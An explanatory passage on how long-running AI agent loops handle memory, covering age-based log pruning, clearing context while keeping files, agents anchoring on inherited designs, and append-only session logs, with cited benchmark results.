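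The system ran for more than 30 days and completed over 500 cycles across four projects. In the best project, the target metric improved 52 per cent from its starting point after more than 200 experiments. There was no control group, so these results show that such a loop can keep running, but not that the small memory helped. A person also gave the agents new directions every three to five days, and these were often the kind of major change that scheduled exploration is meant to produce.

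The log removes entries by age, so a full list of key results loses its oldest entry even if that entry is the best result. At two to four experiments a day, and roughly one decision per experiment, the 15 decisions it keeps cover about four to eight days. An agent could therefore repeat a failure from two weeks earlier, and the paper doesn't report how often this happened.

### Dropping the conversation but keeping the files

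A record of what earlier agents did and concluded prevents the next agent from repeating their failures, but it can also keep that agent working on the first idea. An agent that reads ten entries about boosted trees, each with a suggestion for improving them, has little reason to try anything else. Clearing the conversation doesn't remove this influence, because the saved `train.py` still contains boosted trees.

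Most of the evidence for clearing the conversation comes from older models. GPT-4o-mini usually did better with a short record than with its full history, and on code questions IRCoT scored higher even with no memory than with the full history (31.7 against 27.3). Sonnet 4.5 also needed resets. With a newer model, clearing the context in fork-and-flush raised the average score but did worse than an uninterrupted run on 5 of 11 tasks.

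Clearing the context fails when the files leave out something the next agent needs. Wiping ReAct's memory without adding a record cut its MuSiQue score from 29.6 to 12.2. Clearing also helps little when the model works well with a long context, as Anthropic found with Opus 4.5.

An agent can still abandon a design it inherits from earlier rounds. In one of Anthropic's experiments, an agent spent nine rounds on a conventional, dark-themed web page for an art museum. In the tenth, it scrapped the page and built a three-dimensional gallery that visitors could walk through. The agent had instructions to decide after each evaluation whether to refine the design or try a completely different one. This is a single example, and such instructions had little effect elsewhere.

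A loop could also give different agents different parts of the record. An agent refining the churn model needs all of it. An agent assigned to explore could receive only the results and what they rule out, without the saved model or the suggested repairs, so it would know which attempts had failed without inheriting a plan. None of these studies tested this.

The loop can store what it leaves out of the context. Anthropic's Managed Agents service keeps every event of a session in an append-only log outside the context, and the harness can fetch any part of it later. The engineers chose this because it is hard to know in advance which details a later step will need. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026), the service can now also review past work for recurring mistakes and select memories worth keeping. With a full log, the churn loop could still correct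 a bad round 5 summary in round 30.
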